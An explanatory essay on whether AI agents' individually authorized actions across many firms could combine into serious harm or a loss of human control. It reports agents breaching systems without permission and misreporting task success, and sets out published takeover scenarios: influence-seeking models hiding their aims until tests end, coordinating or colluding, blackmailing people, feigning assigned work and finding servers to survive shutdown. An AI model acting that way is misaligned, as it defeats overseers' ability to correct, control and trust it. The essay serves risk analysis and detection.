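# AI agent actions that are each authorized but together cause harm across many organizations

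## Agents, permissions and what one firm can see

AI agents are software systems that plan and carry out tasks by operating other software, without a person approving every step. Companies and public bodies use them to pay bills, order goods, change program code and write to customers. Each organization sets limits on what its agents may do. One concern in AI safety is that actions within these limits could still combine across many organizations to cause serious harm. Some people argue that an AI takeover could happen this way, with humans losing control. The concern is hard to test, partly because each organization checks and records its own agents' actions and sees little of what other organizations' agents do.

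### How an agent gets its powers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The model plans. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so the system plans, acts and observes in a loop. A "scaffold" gives the model access to tools, such as a memory or an outside service. The harness may also include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

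The developer, the company that trains the model, is usually not the firm that runs the agent. A few developers supply many firms, so agents at two firms that have never dealt with each other may well run on the same model.

An agent needs an account before it can act in any system. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, recommends giving each agent its own account with the minimum access its task requires. But Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, does not require a separate identity. According to its *Payments* guide, the agent uses the cards, funds and permissions of the employee who connected it. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards* page, the audit log attributes the agent's transactions to the agent, so anyone who later wants to know whether the employee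 or the agent made a purchase has to rely on that log.

Firms also connect agents to outside services through lists of operations that the agents may call. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* listing, for a virtual-card service that users can connect to the Claude models, includes operations for viewing transactions, creating cards and changing a card's spending limit. An agent that can call the last of these has some control over spending limits. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that with the company cards the financial company Mercury issues for agents, the firm controls the budget and the eligible merchants, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* similarly describes a firm giving each agent a virtual card with its own spending limit and restrictions on merchant category.

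Together, such grants make up an agent's permission, the set of actions, amounts and systems that the firm allows it. An action is authorized if it falls within that set, even if the firm would not approve of its wider effect. Measuring how widely firms grant such authority requires field data.

### A payment, from request to receipt

Card networks have built schemes for payments by agents. Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay in April 2025 and requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. According to Mastercard's chief digital officer (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*), a registered agent pays with an "agentic token", a cryptographic credential that replaces the card number and makes the transaction traceable. Merchants can verify the agent's identity through the network service that delivers their websites, and the agent enters a one-time code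 in the ordinary card fields, so merchants don't need to write new software. Merchants that want closer integration can also receive data on the customer's intent, including basket contents, transaction limits and the period of validity. These data also serve as an audit trail for disputes.

Visa Intelligent Commerce works similarly. When a cardholder first enrols a card, Visa issues a token to replace the card number, and the bank that issued the card may ask for further proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode. The token works only for purchases that one particular agent makes for the cardholder. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes the steps in each purchase. The cardholder states what to buy and confirms their identity. The agent sends Visa an instruction, which must contain a description, an expiry time and a decline threshold (an amount and a currency),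 and receives an identification number. Once the cardholder has picked a product and a card, the agent uses that number to request the payment credential, pays through the ordinary payment system and reports the result to Visa. The bank approves or declines the charge as it would any other, based on the account's status, the available funds and signs of fraud.

In that workflow a person still chooses the product. Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, also covers purchases made with nobody present. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs an "open mandate" in advance, which states the limits, and the agent later signs a "closed mandate" for one purchase. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification, an open mandate permits a payment of up to $200 to a single merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a closed mandate for $199 thirteen seconds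 after the open mandate is created. Three kinds of party then check the purchase.

| Party | What it verifies | What it can later produce as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The order matches the one the merchant signed and meets the limits in the user's checkout mandate | Checkout mandate and receipt |
| Credential provider (the source of the payment credential) and, where applicable, the card network | The payment mandate is genuine, and the payee, amount and date meet its limits | Payment mandate and receipt |
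| Merchant's payment processor | The credential fits this particular order | Payment mandate and receipt |

A user can set a budget for a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly. If the budget is *B* and the agent has already made payments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₋₁, the verifier accepts a new payment *a*ₙ only if *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*. The sum includes only payments made under that mandate. If 200 firms each sign a mandate with a budget of $1,000 and all their agents pay the same recipient, the recipient can collect $200,000 without any payment failing the budget check.

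Privacy rules further limit what one firm can see. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the parts of the open mandate that a verifier needs, and the payment mandate contains a hash of the order (a short digital fingerprint) instead of the order itself. The card network can therefore confirm that a payment belongs to an order without learning what the customer bought. Mastercard and Google apply the same principle in Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the parties share "only the minimum necessary information". This is sensible protection for customers, but it also means that only the shopping agent's side can produce the records of both the order and the payment, unless one company plays several roles.

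EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has proposed a broader approach. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, a shared service could track a mandate's status for all the parties involved, including when a spending limit covers several purchases. But it would still track each customer's mandate separately.

### Orders, code and messages

A purchase order is a firm's written offer to buy stated goods at a stated price. Typically, an agent enters a request in the firm's purchasing software, which checks the amount against the remaining budget and the supplier against an approved list. Most firms also require a manager to approve orders above a set amount. If that threshold is $5,000 and an agent orders $4,000 of packaging, no manager has to see the order. The supplier checks its stock, its price and the customer's credit before accepting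 or refusing. AP2 has a step much like the supplier's acceptance. The merchant signs the contents of the order, and the agent's mandate includes a hash of the signed version, so any later change would be detectable.

The buyer's software records who made the request, who approved it, the amount and the time. The supplier enters the order in its own books. A supplier sees the orders all its customers place with it, but it cannot see what they order elsewhere and usually has no reason to ask why several of them want the same thing. An agent may also act for the supplier. Mastercard gives the example of a small textile firm whose agent arranges sourcing, payment terms and logistics with a foreign supplier and then pays with a virtual corporate card token, so that the order and the payment are part of one task.

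A coding agent usually records its changes to a program's source code, called commits, on a separate branch, then asks to merge them into the main version. The platform that hosts the code checks that the agent's account has write access. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the changes. The firm decides how many approvals a merge needs and whether another agent may give them. The platform keeps a record of the changes, the account that made them, the test results, the approvals and the time of the merge, which probably makes code the best documented of these actions. Reid and colleagues note that software suits agents well because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. But the tests examine only one program, and a reviewer who approves the addition of an outside software library cannot tell from the firm's own records whether agents at fifty other firms added the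 same library that week.

Outgoing messages tend to get the fewest checks. The mail server confirms that the account may send. Some firms also scan messages for confidential data, cap the number an agent can send, or require a person to approve external messages. Cragg recommends human approval for irreversible actions, in which he includes external communications, deletions, payments and access changes. The recipient's server checks that the message comes from the domain it claims and filters out spam. Both servers log the sender, the recipient and the time, but firms differ on whether they keep the text.

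In each of these procedures, someone compares one action with one set of rules: a card network with a customer's instruction, a manager with a budget, a reviewer with a codebase, a mail administrator with a sending policy. Nobody involved is assigned to find out what other firms' agents are doing. Banks, card networks and large mail providers come closest, because they use data from many customers to score fraud or filter spam. But these systems are designed to detect stolen cards and unwanted mail, so a good fraud filter lets through a genuine payment by a verified agent to a real supplier.

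The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, concludes that failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach" can emerge between agents. It distinguishes systems that one organization governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Card payments, for example, run under common rules, but few rules govern an email from one firm's agent to a stranger's agent.

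### Four routes to a combined effect

Suppose agents at several hundred firms each order a little more than usual of the same industrial component, leaving none for other buyers. Every order is below its firm's threshold and goes to an approved supplier. The shortage is a combined effect, meaning one that many actions at different firms bring about together. It could arise in at least four ways.

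An outside operator could divide the job among firms, perhaps by posing as a different customer at each one and ordering products that need the component. The firms' agents could then buy the parts without any information about the plan, which only the operator would have. The department's summary describes a related technique, the Sybil attack, in which one agent presents itself as many separate counterparties.

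Alternatively, the agents could be copies of one model and share an aim that the model acquired in training. They might not need to exchange messages, because a copy that aimed to cause the shortage could expect the others to have the same aim and choose its own order accordingly. This possibility does not show that any existing model has such an aim.

Communication is a more familiar route. Buyers' agents might tell one another to stock up, openly or through a supplier's agent, without necessarily intending harm. The department describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system and one of them invented a contact list. A second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had existed, and the whole group began trying to "recover" it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been one. Agents can also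 communicate without explicit messages. In the department's illustration of tacit collusion, two sellers' agents watch each other's prices and match every increase. This is a borderline case, but it counts as communication because each agent adjusts its price to the other's, and the prices carry the information.

Finally, all the agents might read the same news report of a coming shortage and order early, without anyone planning it or any agent taking account of the others. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to respond alike because they share its blind spots and biases.

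An outside plan, a shared aim or communication coordinates agents' actions by fitting them to one another, whereas a common reaction to the news only makes them correlated. One way to tell the two apart is to consider what an agent would do if the others dropped out. An agent reacting only to the news would place the same order, while a participant in a plan, or the operator behind it, would have reason to act differently. This test requires access to the messages, the plan or the model, and a purchasing log contains none of them. In all four cases the firm's record shows the same ordinary order. The difference matters for remedies, because an investigator who searches for a hidden message or a common instigator will find neither when the agents have only responded to the same news, even though the component will be just as scarce.

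### Authorized actions and broken permissions

Much of the public record concerns agents that took actions nobody had authorized. ITPro cites the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian national healthcare database, which became known in September. Neither system's owner had given the agents permission to enter.

The line is less clear inside a firm, because an agent's technical access may be wider than its permission. If a firm tells an agent only to read a database but gives it an account that can also delete records, the database will accept a deletion that the firm has forbidden. Cragg therefore advises firms to build limits into the systems the agent uses instead of relying on instructions to the agent. He also advises them to log every action in a store that the agent cannot alter, since an agent may report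 that a task went well when it did not.

Local monitoring, meaning checks that use only one firm's records, can detect a broken permission because the firm can compare its log with the rule. Firms can still miss the violation. Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still did not catch what its agents were doing. When an agent's actions are all authorized, however, a firm that reads every line of its log will find no broken rule. Incidents of intrusion are therefore good evidence that agents can exceed their limits and that their operators can miss it, but much weaker evidence about harm from agents that stay within their limits.

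## The argument that permitted actions could add up to a loss of control

The argument that authorized actions could end in a loss of human control has five premises:

1. Agents running on a few models act for very many firms.
2. These agents share an aim, or behave alike for some other reason.
3. They can fit their actions to one another.
4. The total of what they do is enough to bring about a major outcome.
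5. People cannot notice the outcome and reverse it in time.

In a takeover, agents deliberately end human control. To do this, they must prefer an outcome that people would resist, and they must act together, with enough combined power, before anyone can stop them. Reliance on a few models makes a takeover easier but is not necessary, because agents on rival models might also form an alliance.

Agents can cause a lesser harm, such as a component shortage, just by reacting to the same news, with no hidden aim and no contact with one another. Buyers may notice the shortage at once and still wait months for parts, so the harm occurs even though people can eventually reverse it.

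If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. But people could also lose control in other ways, and one published version of the argument does not require the agents to share an aim or coordinate.

### Few models, many firms

A fault in an AI model that ten thousand firms use can affect all of them on the same day, and so could a hidden aim. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines the kind of economy in which this would matter most. In his scenario, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and make most financial trades before anything goes badly wrong. Few people understand these areas in detail, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.

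*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) bases its argument on the number of AI systems that could exist. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million. The estimate does not cover how many firms would employ the copies or what those firms would let them do.

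However, firms may not want copies of one model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect businesses to buy cheaper, specialised agents because the most advanced models will cost too much for most tasks. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse groups of agents are more likely than a single superintelligent agent to make deep intellectual breakthroughs. Varied agents would be less likely to share a fault. But agents that differ in price and purpose may still be built on the same base model, and could then share some of its faults.

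This dispute is largely about measurable facts. Developers know how many customers use each model, and firms can find out which model each of their agents runs on. The share of payments, orders or code changes that agents on each model carry out would be more useful than a count of firms, since ten large banks may matter more than a thousand small shops. Researchers would also need to test whether agents built on the same model still make the same mistakes after they have been specialised.

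### Where a shared aim could come from

Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking version would benefit from scoring well, because developers and firms give more work to systems that perform. Its score may be the same as that of a version whose only goal is to do its job. Christiano (2019) bases his account of a takeover in *What failure looks like* on this selection effect. He expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless at first, for example by earning money for their owners or giving reasonable policy advice. Nearly all their actions in this period could be authorized.

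Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. Influence would be useful for many different goals, while the goal a developer intends is a narrow target. However, training changes models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for a hidden aim to improve its score. In his 2023 talk, he called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of percent.

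*What failure looks like* argues that testing models for hidden aims and keeping only those that seem straightforward rewards seeming straightforward, which an influence-seeking system could learn to do. If the systems become too sophisticated for people to check, developers will have to automate the checks, and the automated checkers may have hidden aims too.

Agents at different firms also have opposing jobs. A buyer's agent tries to lower the price that a seller's agent tries to raise, and it is not obvious why they would unite against the people they work for. One reply is that agents with different goals can still gain from cooperating unless one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In Christiano's example, each system wants a high score for itself on the measurements its trainers use, and all of them could keep their high scores if people lost the power to correct the measurements.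 But such an alliance would be fragile, because some agents might do better by siding with people, and any member that grew strong enough could turn on the others.

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement. Christiano expects that if the danger is real, researchers will probably see clear evidence of it in advance. But showing that a model has a hidden aim is easier than showing that it has none, because a model that detects a test may behave well until the test is over.

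### Whether agents would trust one another

An agent that joins a takeover will probably lose if no others join, because its firm can switch it off, so it needs good reason to expect that they will. A copy of a model can use its own choice to predict what the other copies will do. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can exchange information much faster than people, that copies are less likely to have conflicting goals, and that one coordinating agent can deal with every member of a group directly. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that AI systems could even merge their goals and become clones of each other, which would avoid many of the coordination problems that limit human organizations. Christiano replied that this would add to the risk without changing its broad outline.

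Copies at different firms, however, have different instructions and records, so they may not all reach the same conclusion. They also have no easy way to verify who is contacting them. If agents recruited one another by email, an investigator could pose as an agent and ask about the plan. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could open their own email accounts and write to each other, but he does not go into detail or explain how they would know whom to trust. Better means of verification would probably help firms too, because a tool that let one agent inspect another's intentions could also let a firm inspect its own agent's.

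In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler rejects the assumption that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. Agents spread across many firms meet some of the conditions that make collusion easier and some that make it harder.

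| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Agents at many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Many |
| The plan works with partial support | One defector can ruin the plan | A shortage can happen with partial support; a secret takeover could fail after one report |
| Similar histories and aims | Diverse histories and opposing aims | Similar training where firms use the same model, but different instructions |
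| Free communication | Few, controlled channels | Often open, since many agents can send messages outside the firm |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, hard to observe | Repeated, but mostly visible only to the firms involved |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants lack this knowledge | Uncertain |

Drexler's original argument concerned question-answering systems that a designer sets up to check one another. The designer can choose different models to propose and criticise answers, and can restrict contact between them. Nobody arranges the whole economy this way. Firms choose agents mainly for price and quality, and have little reason to ask which model their suppliers use. Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it does not show that agents at different firms would fail to collude.

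*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) takes a middle position. It argues that AI systems will have better tools for cooperation and so will probably cooperate more with each other than with humans, but it leaves open how far this will go. It compares the problem to the US constitution, which works only if politicians have limited ability to collude. Agents may also be bad at working together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists miscoordination and conflict alongside collusion as ways groups of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination or conflict could ruin a takeover plan.

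Several of the conditions in the table are measurable. Firms can record which outside parties their agents contact, and researchers can test whether agents recognise copies of themselves and cooperate with them more readily than with other models. Researchers would find it much harder to test whether agents would trust each other with a plan that could get them all shut down.

### Rival systems as a balance of power

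Many companies and governments will have capable AI systems, but Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among these systems would not help if they had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. He writes that the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. This follows from his assumptions, but people who expect AI systems to keep each other in check would dispute that the systems would be willing to coordinate. Karnofsky openly starts from the assumption that humans have for some reason built AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he considers what would happen next.

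Christiano agrees that one misbehaving system would not usually be a problem, because others would oppose it or alert people. The danger he sees is that all the systems could change their expectations of one another at once. Rebellion is a losing strategy while each system expects the rest to stay loyal, so none rebels, but if each expects the rest to rebel, the others no longer deter it. Both situations are stable in the sense that no single system gains by acting differently, and Christiano compares them to the situations before and during a revolt or coup.

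A war could lead loyal systems to rebel by making it harder for people to detect problems and respond. A few strange failures could also lead other systems to predict that people were losing control, and each new failure would strengthen that prediction. Or the systems could signal each other to rebel. Christiano adds that loyalty becomes less stable as takeover becomes easier, since fewer systems have to rebel before the rest can predict that they would succeed.

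This explains how a balance of power could hold for years and then collapse, but it does not show that agents at thousands of firms could all recognise the same moment. A signal clear enough for them would often be clear to people too, and firms could suspend their agents when a war or a large cyberattack began. Researchers can at least measure whether an AI system reports misconduct by another system, and whether it reports a copy of itself less often. Those tests would take place while people were in control, so they would be weaker evidence of what systems would do if control seemed to be slipping.

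### From small permissions to decisive power

A thousand agents that are each authorized to spend $5,000 can spend $5 million in total, far too little to control a country. More agents could spend more, but a purchasing agent still cannot command an army or change a law. The objection is therefore partly that many small permissions of one kind do not automatically add up to a different kind of power that none of the firms has granted.

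One reply is that firms will give AI agents larger permissions over time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push firms to do this, because an AI system can act faster if it chooses investments or suppliers without waiting for a manager. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems already manage factories and would fight any war. This reply therefore assumes permissions larger than today's $5,000 limit, and the disagreement is partly about how much authority firms and governments will give AI systems.

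Tomašev and colleagues offer another reply, their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear in a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. Standard protocols that let agents find and use each other's services would make such combinations easier. Tomašev and colleagues stress that such a network is only a future possibility, and that high costs of connecting agents could delay it.

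Their example shows that agents can combine skills, but it doesn't show that they can combine authority. Four agents that can analyse a company together may have no permission to buy its shares. The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the idea that copies trust each other. A network gains abilities when its members vary, but under Drexler's conditions variety makes collusion harder. Specialised agents built on one base model might have both varied abilities and mutual trust, though probably less of each.

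Karnofsky describes how AI systems might move from ordinary work to decisive power. They could earn money, recruit human allies to rent servers and property, and gradually set up a base where they could build robots or weapons. But no firm would permit several of the steps he describes, in which the systems exploit security holes, blackmail people and make it look as though they are still doing their assigned work. In his account, authorized actions help the systems reach a position of strength before they break the rules.

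The same is true of most of Christiano's 2019 scenario, in which automated systems stop behaving as intended during a crisis. He also says that influence-seeking systems might take control while operating legally, but gives few details. The published arguments therefore support a takeover that begins with authorized actions much better than one that consists entirely of them. The objection is weaker for lesser harms, because small orders can exhaust a scarce component without anyone gaining a new kind of power.

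Physical delay is another obstacle. Software can send a thousand orders in a second, but parts take weeks to deliver and factories take years to build. AI systems would also depend on the human workers who maintain power stations and data centres. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could use human allies and remotely operated robots, and Christiano's scenario assumes extensive automation before any takeover. Delay helps people only if they use the time to find out what is happening. It can also hurt them, because replacing stolen or misdirected parts takes as long as producing the originals. Much of this can be measured. Firms could add up what their agents are allowed to spend and control, and industries know their delivery times and how many workers their plants need.

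### Noticing in time and switching agents off

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points to civil wars and revolutions, where people can move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. According to *What failure looks like*, managing small failures well could prevent the medium-sized ones that would otherwise alert people. In his talk, Christiano says that if developers penalise a system in training for seizing control of a server, it may learn either never to seize control or to wait until nobody can penalise it.

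Christiano's main concern in 2019 was a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. He expects the worst case to begin with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly and worsen the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions their training did not cover. Frightened people then make mistakes too. After an ordinary disaster people can usually rebuild, but here they would still face capable, influence-seeking systems that they might be unable to remove.

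Early detection is harder when each firm sees only its own agents. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when many agents contribute to one result. They also warn that people may not immediately recognize general intelligence that emerges in a network. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Both would require monitoring that pools records from several organizations.

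If people do notice, they can revoke the agents' access. Concentration makes a common fault dangerous, but it also makes revoking access easier, because a developer that hosts its own model can cut it off from every firm at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose further safeguards for markets where agents trade with each other. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a verified owner, and overseers could cancel its credentials and freeze its assets. Automatic "circuit breakers" would raise transaction costs or limit an agent's speed when activity looked abnormal, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity. These safeguards are designed for a controlled market, so they would not cover an agent that deals with strangers by email.

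Revocation has limits even when everyone agrees on it. A developer cannot withdraw a model that firms have downloaded and run on their own computers. Switching off agents would also stop useful work, such as paying staff and ordering medicine, so firms that could no longer do that work by hand might hesitate. Karnofsky accepts that shutdown would make things harder for AI systems, but thinks a large population of them could find servers that people did not control, though he calls his account of how they would do so speculative. In early 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of that time turned against them. Firms now give agents more access, so his judgement would need reassessing.

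A firm can assess part of this risk before a crisis by listing its agents, switching them all off for a day, and recording how long the shutdown takes and which tasks fail. Developers could run similar exercises with their largest customers. The results would show whether people could manage without agents, but not how a hostile system would resist being switched off.

### Losing influence without any plan

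Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that requires no shared aim or coordination. In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human work. US consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems replace most human workers, people will earn a smaller share of income and have less influence through spending or strikes.

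Each decision can be ordinary. A firm uses an agent for bookkeeping because it is cheaper than an employee, then lets it choose suppliers because managers are slow. Firms that keep stricter human oversight lose business to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but have less and less influence over economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

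Christiano's *What failure looks like* also describes a slow loss of control, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, a company's profits rise because it manipulates its customers, or reported crime falls because the police suppress complaints. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they may never agree on a moment when control was lost. Christiano presents this as a result of failing to make individual systems do what people want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers solved that problem.

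One objection is that people would see the change coming and prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures on business, politics and culture reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. A critic could reply that voters would still have time to act, since this process is slower than a sudden takeover. Whether they could prevent the change therefore depends largely on whether political institutions weaken before people use them.

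Another objection is that when earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs because it may outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs. They accept that people might still receive income from investments or government payments, but think people would have less influence over the economy.

Statisticians already track labour's share of income and consumer spending, and they could survey firms to find out how many hiring and purchasing decisions involve no human. A fall in labour's share would not prove that people were losing control, because it can have other causes. No one knows how far it could fall before people lost effective control.

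This version of the argument relies most fully on authorized actions. A firm monitoring its own agents would see each one doing its job. It could still revoke their permissions, but it would risk losing business to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to slow the process and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

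## What calculation shows about limits and detection

Even without data from working agents, simple calculations can test whether small authorized actions can add up to serious harm and whether anyone could detect the pattern. They cannot show that agents would act this way. The figures for firms, orders, payments, code changes and detection rates are illustrative. They were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real market. Only figures attributed to a named publication are research results.

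### Orders and payments add up

Suppose 3,000 firms each buy about 300 units of a component a month, and its makers have another 60,000 units to spare. If every firm's agent orders 20 extra units, the spare supply is gone. Each agent may order up to 1,000 units a month, so an order of 320 attracts no attention.

A limit like this protects the firm's budget but does little to protect the market. If all 3,000 agents ordered as much as they are permitted to, they would order 3 million units from makers that can supply 960,000. Limits alone would protect the spare supply only if firms held every agent to fewer than 20 units above its usual order, and a firm with a busy month would then run out of parts.

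A smaller group could cause the same shortage, but each member would have to order more. A hundred firms that each order 600 extra units also use up the 60,000, and each stays below its limit of 1,000. Spreading the same extra orders over more firms makes each order less conspicuous, because a manager is less likely to question an order for 320 units than one for 900.

Chance would almost never produce such a total if the firms' orders varied independently. Suppose the standard deviation (SD) of one firm's monthly order, a measure of how far it typically differs from the average, is 100 units. Because high orders at some firms offset low orders at others, the SD of the total is only about 5,500 units. An extra 60,000 units is about eleven times that, so the orders must have a common cause, such as a plan, a news report or a shared model.

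When orders from many buyers add up, suppliers can notice more easily than buyers can, because their stock falls. But if ten suppliers share the market, each may have accepted many of the orders before it notices anything unusual. Payments add up in the same way. A bank with $100 million in ready cash runs out if 2,000 firms each withdraw $50,000 on the same day. People have also caused harm through permitted transactions without AI.

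### Code changes can be harmful only in combination

Two code changes that are harmless on their own can cause a fault together. Suppose an agent at one firm removes a date check from a shared software library, because the programs that use the library all check dates themselves. On the same day, an agent at another firm removes the check from one of those programs, because the library already does it. Each reviewer sees a sensible change and approves it, and afterwards nothing checks the dates in that program.

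Among *n* changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agent changes a day produce about 50 million pairs. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take about 210 people working an eight-hour day, while reviewing each pair for one minute would take about 104,000. If a fault needs three changes, there are about 167 billion combinations to check. The number of combinations also grows over time, because today's changes can combine with last year's.

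At this scale, if one pair of changes in ten million were harmful, about five harmful pairs would occur by chance each day. Limiting how many changes an agent may make would not prevent them, since two changes are enough to cause harm.

A program that checked 1,000 pairs a second would finish a day's pairs in about 14 hours, but it would need more than five years for the triples. Engineers can also skip combinations of changes that never run together. If the 10,000 changes belonged to 500 separate systems with 20 changes each, only 95,000 pairs would remain. This shortcut requires knowing which systems are really separate, and a firm may not know what software its suppliers run. Engineers can instead test the assembled software without listing pairs, but those tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

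### Messages can tip a threshold

A message can change what its recipients do, and their actions may then influence others. The sociologist Granovetter modeled this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In the model, each person chooses between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must join before that person does. Thresholds vary because people differ in what they stand to gain and how much they fear arrest.

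In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The same person breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter expects newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He warns against using what a group did to infer what its members wanted.

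One message could restart the stalled riot by persuading either of the two people with threshold 2 to join early. There would then be two rioters, so the other person with threshold 2 would join, followed by the person with threshold 3, and eventually everyone. Purchasing agents could behave similarly if each started stocking up after hearing that enough other buyers were doing so. An agent with permission to send one email could then set off a rush, and a cap on the number of emails would not stop it.

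The model has a simple general form. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are at or below *x*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when the share no longer changes. Granovetter also tried normally distributed (bell-curve) thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As he increased their standard deviation (SD), the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at an SD of about 12.2. With the same average threshold, solving his equation gives about four rioters for an SD of 12 and nearly everyone for an SD of 13. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised* credits Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in joining to how that interest varies.

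These cascades are also easy to disrupt. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 was equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. Another 14% have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half the crowds therefore produce no rioters or only one. In simulations where people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour, the full riot usually collapsed too, and in most settings a single rioter was the most common result.

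It would therefore be hard for anyone trying to cause a cascade to predict whether one message would work, or for a monitor to tell which message was dangerous. The simple model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, but an agent may know only what a few trading partners tell it. Payments can add up, and they can also push others past their thresholds. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the applications of such models, because a customer may withdraw money once enough others have.

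### Detection at one firm and at many

Suppose each firm summarizes its agents' activity each month as one number, such as units ordered, and scores it by how many standard deviations (SDs) it is above the firm's usual level. In ordinary months this score follows a normal distribution, and when a harmful pattern is present it rises by 0.2 SD on average. In the component-order example above, one SD was 100 units, so this rise equals the extra 20 units.

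A firm that accepts a 1% false alarm rate investigates when its number is more than 2.33 SDs above normal. The pattern adds 0.2 SDs, so in an affected month the firm investigates if ordinary variation adds more than 2.13 SDs. The firm therefore detects the pattern in 1.7% of affected months, only 0.7 percentage points more often than it raises a false alarm in a normal month.

Now suppose 400 firms send their numbers to a shared monitor, which takes the average. If the firms vary independently, the SD of the average is 1/√400, or 0.05. The pattern still raises the average by 0.2, which is now four SDs. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the monitor detects the pattern about 95% of the time. One firm could reach the same rate by averaging its own numbers over 400 months, if the pattern lasted that long.

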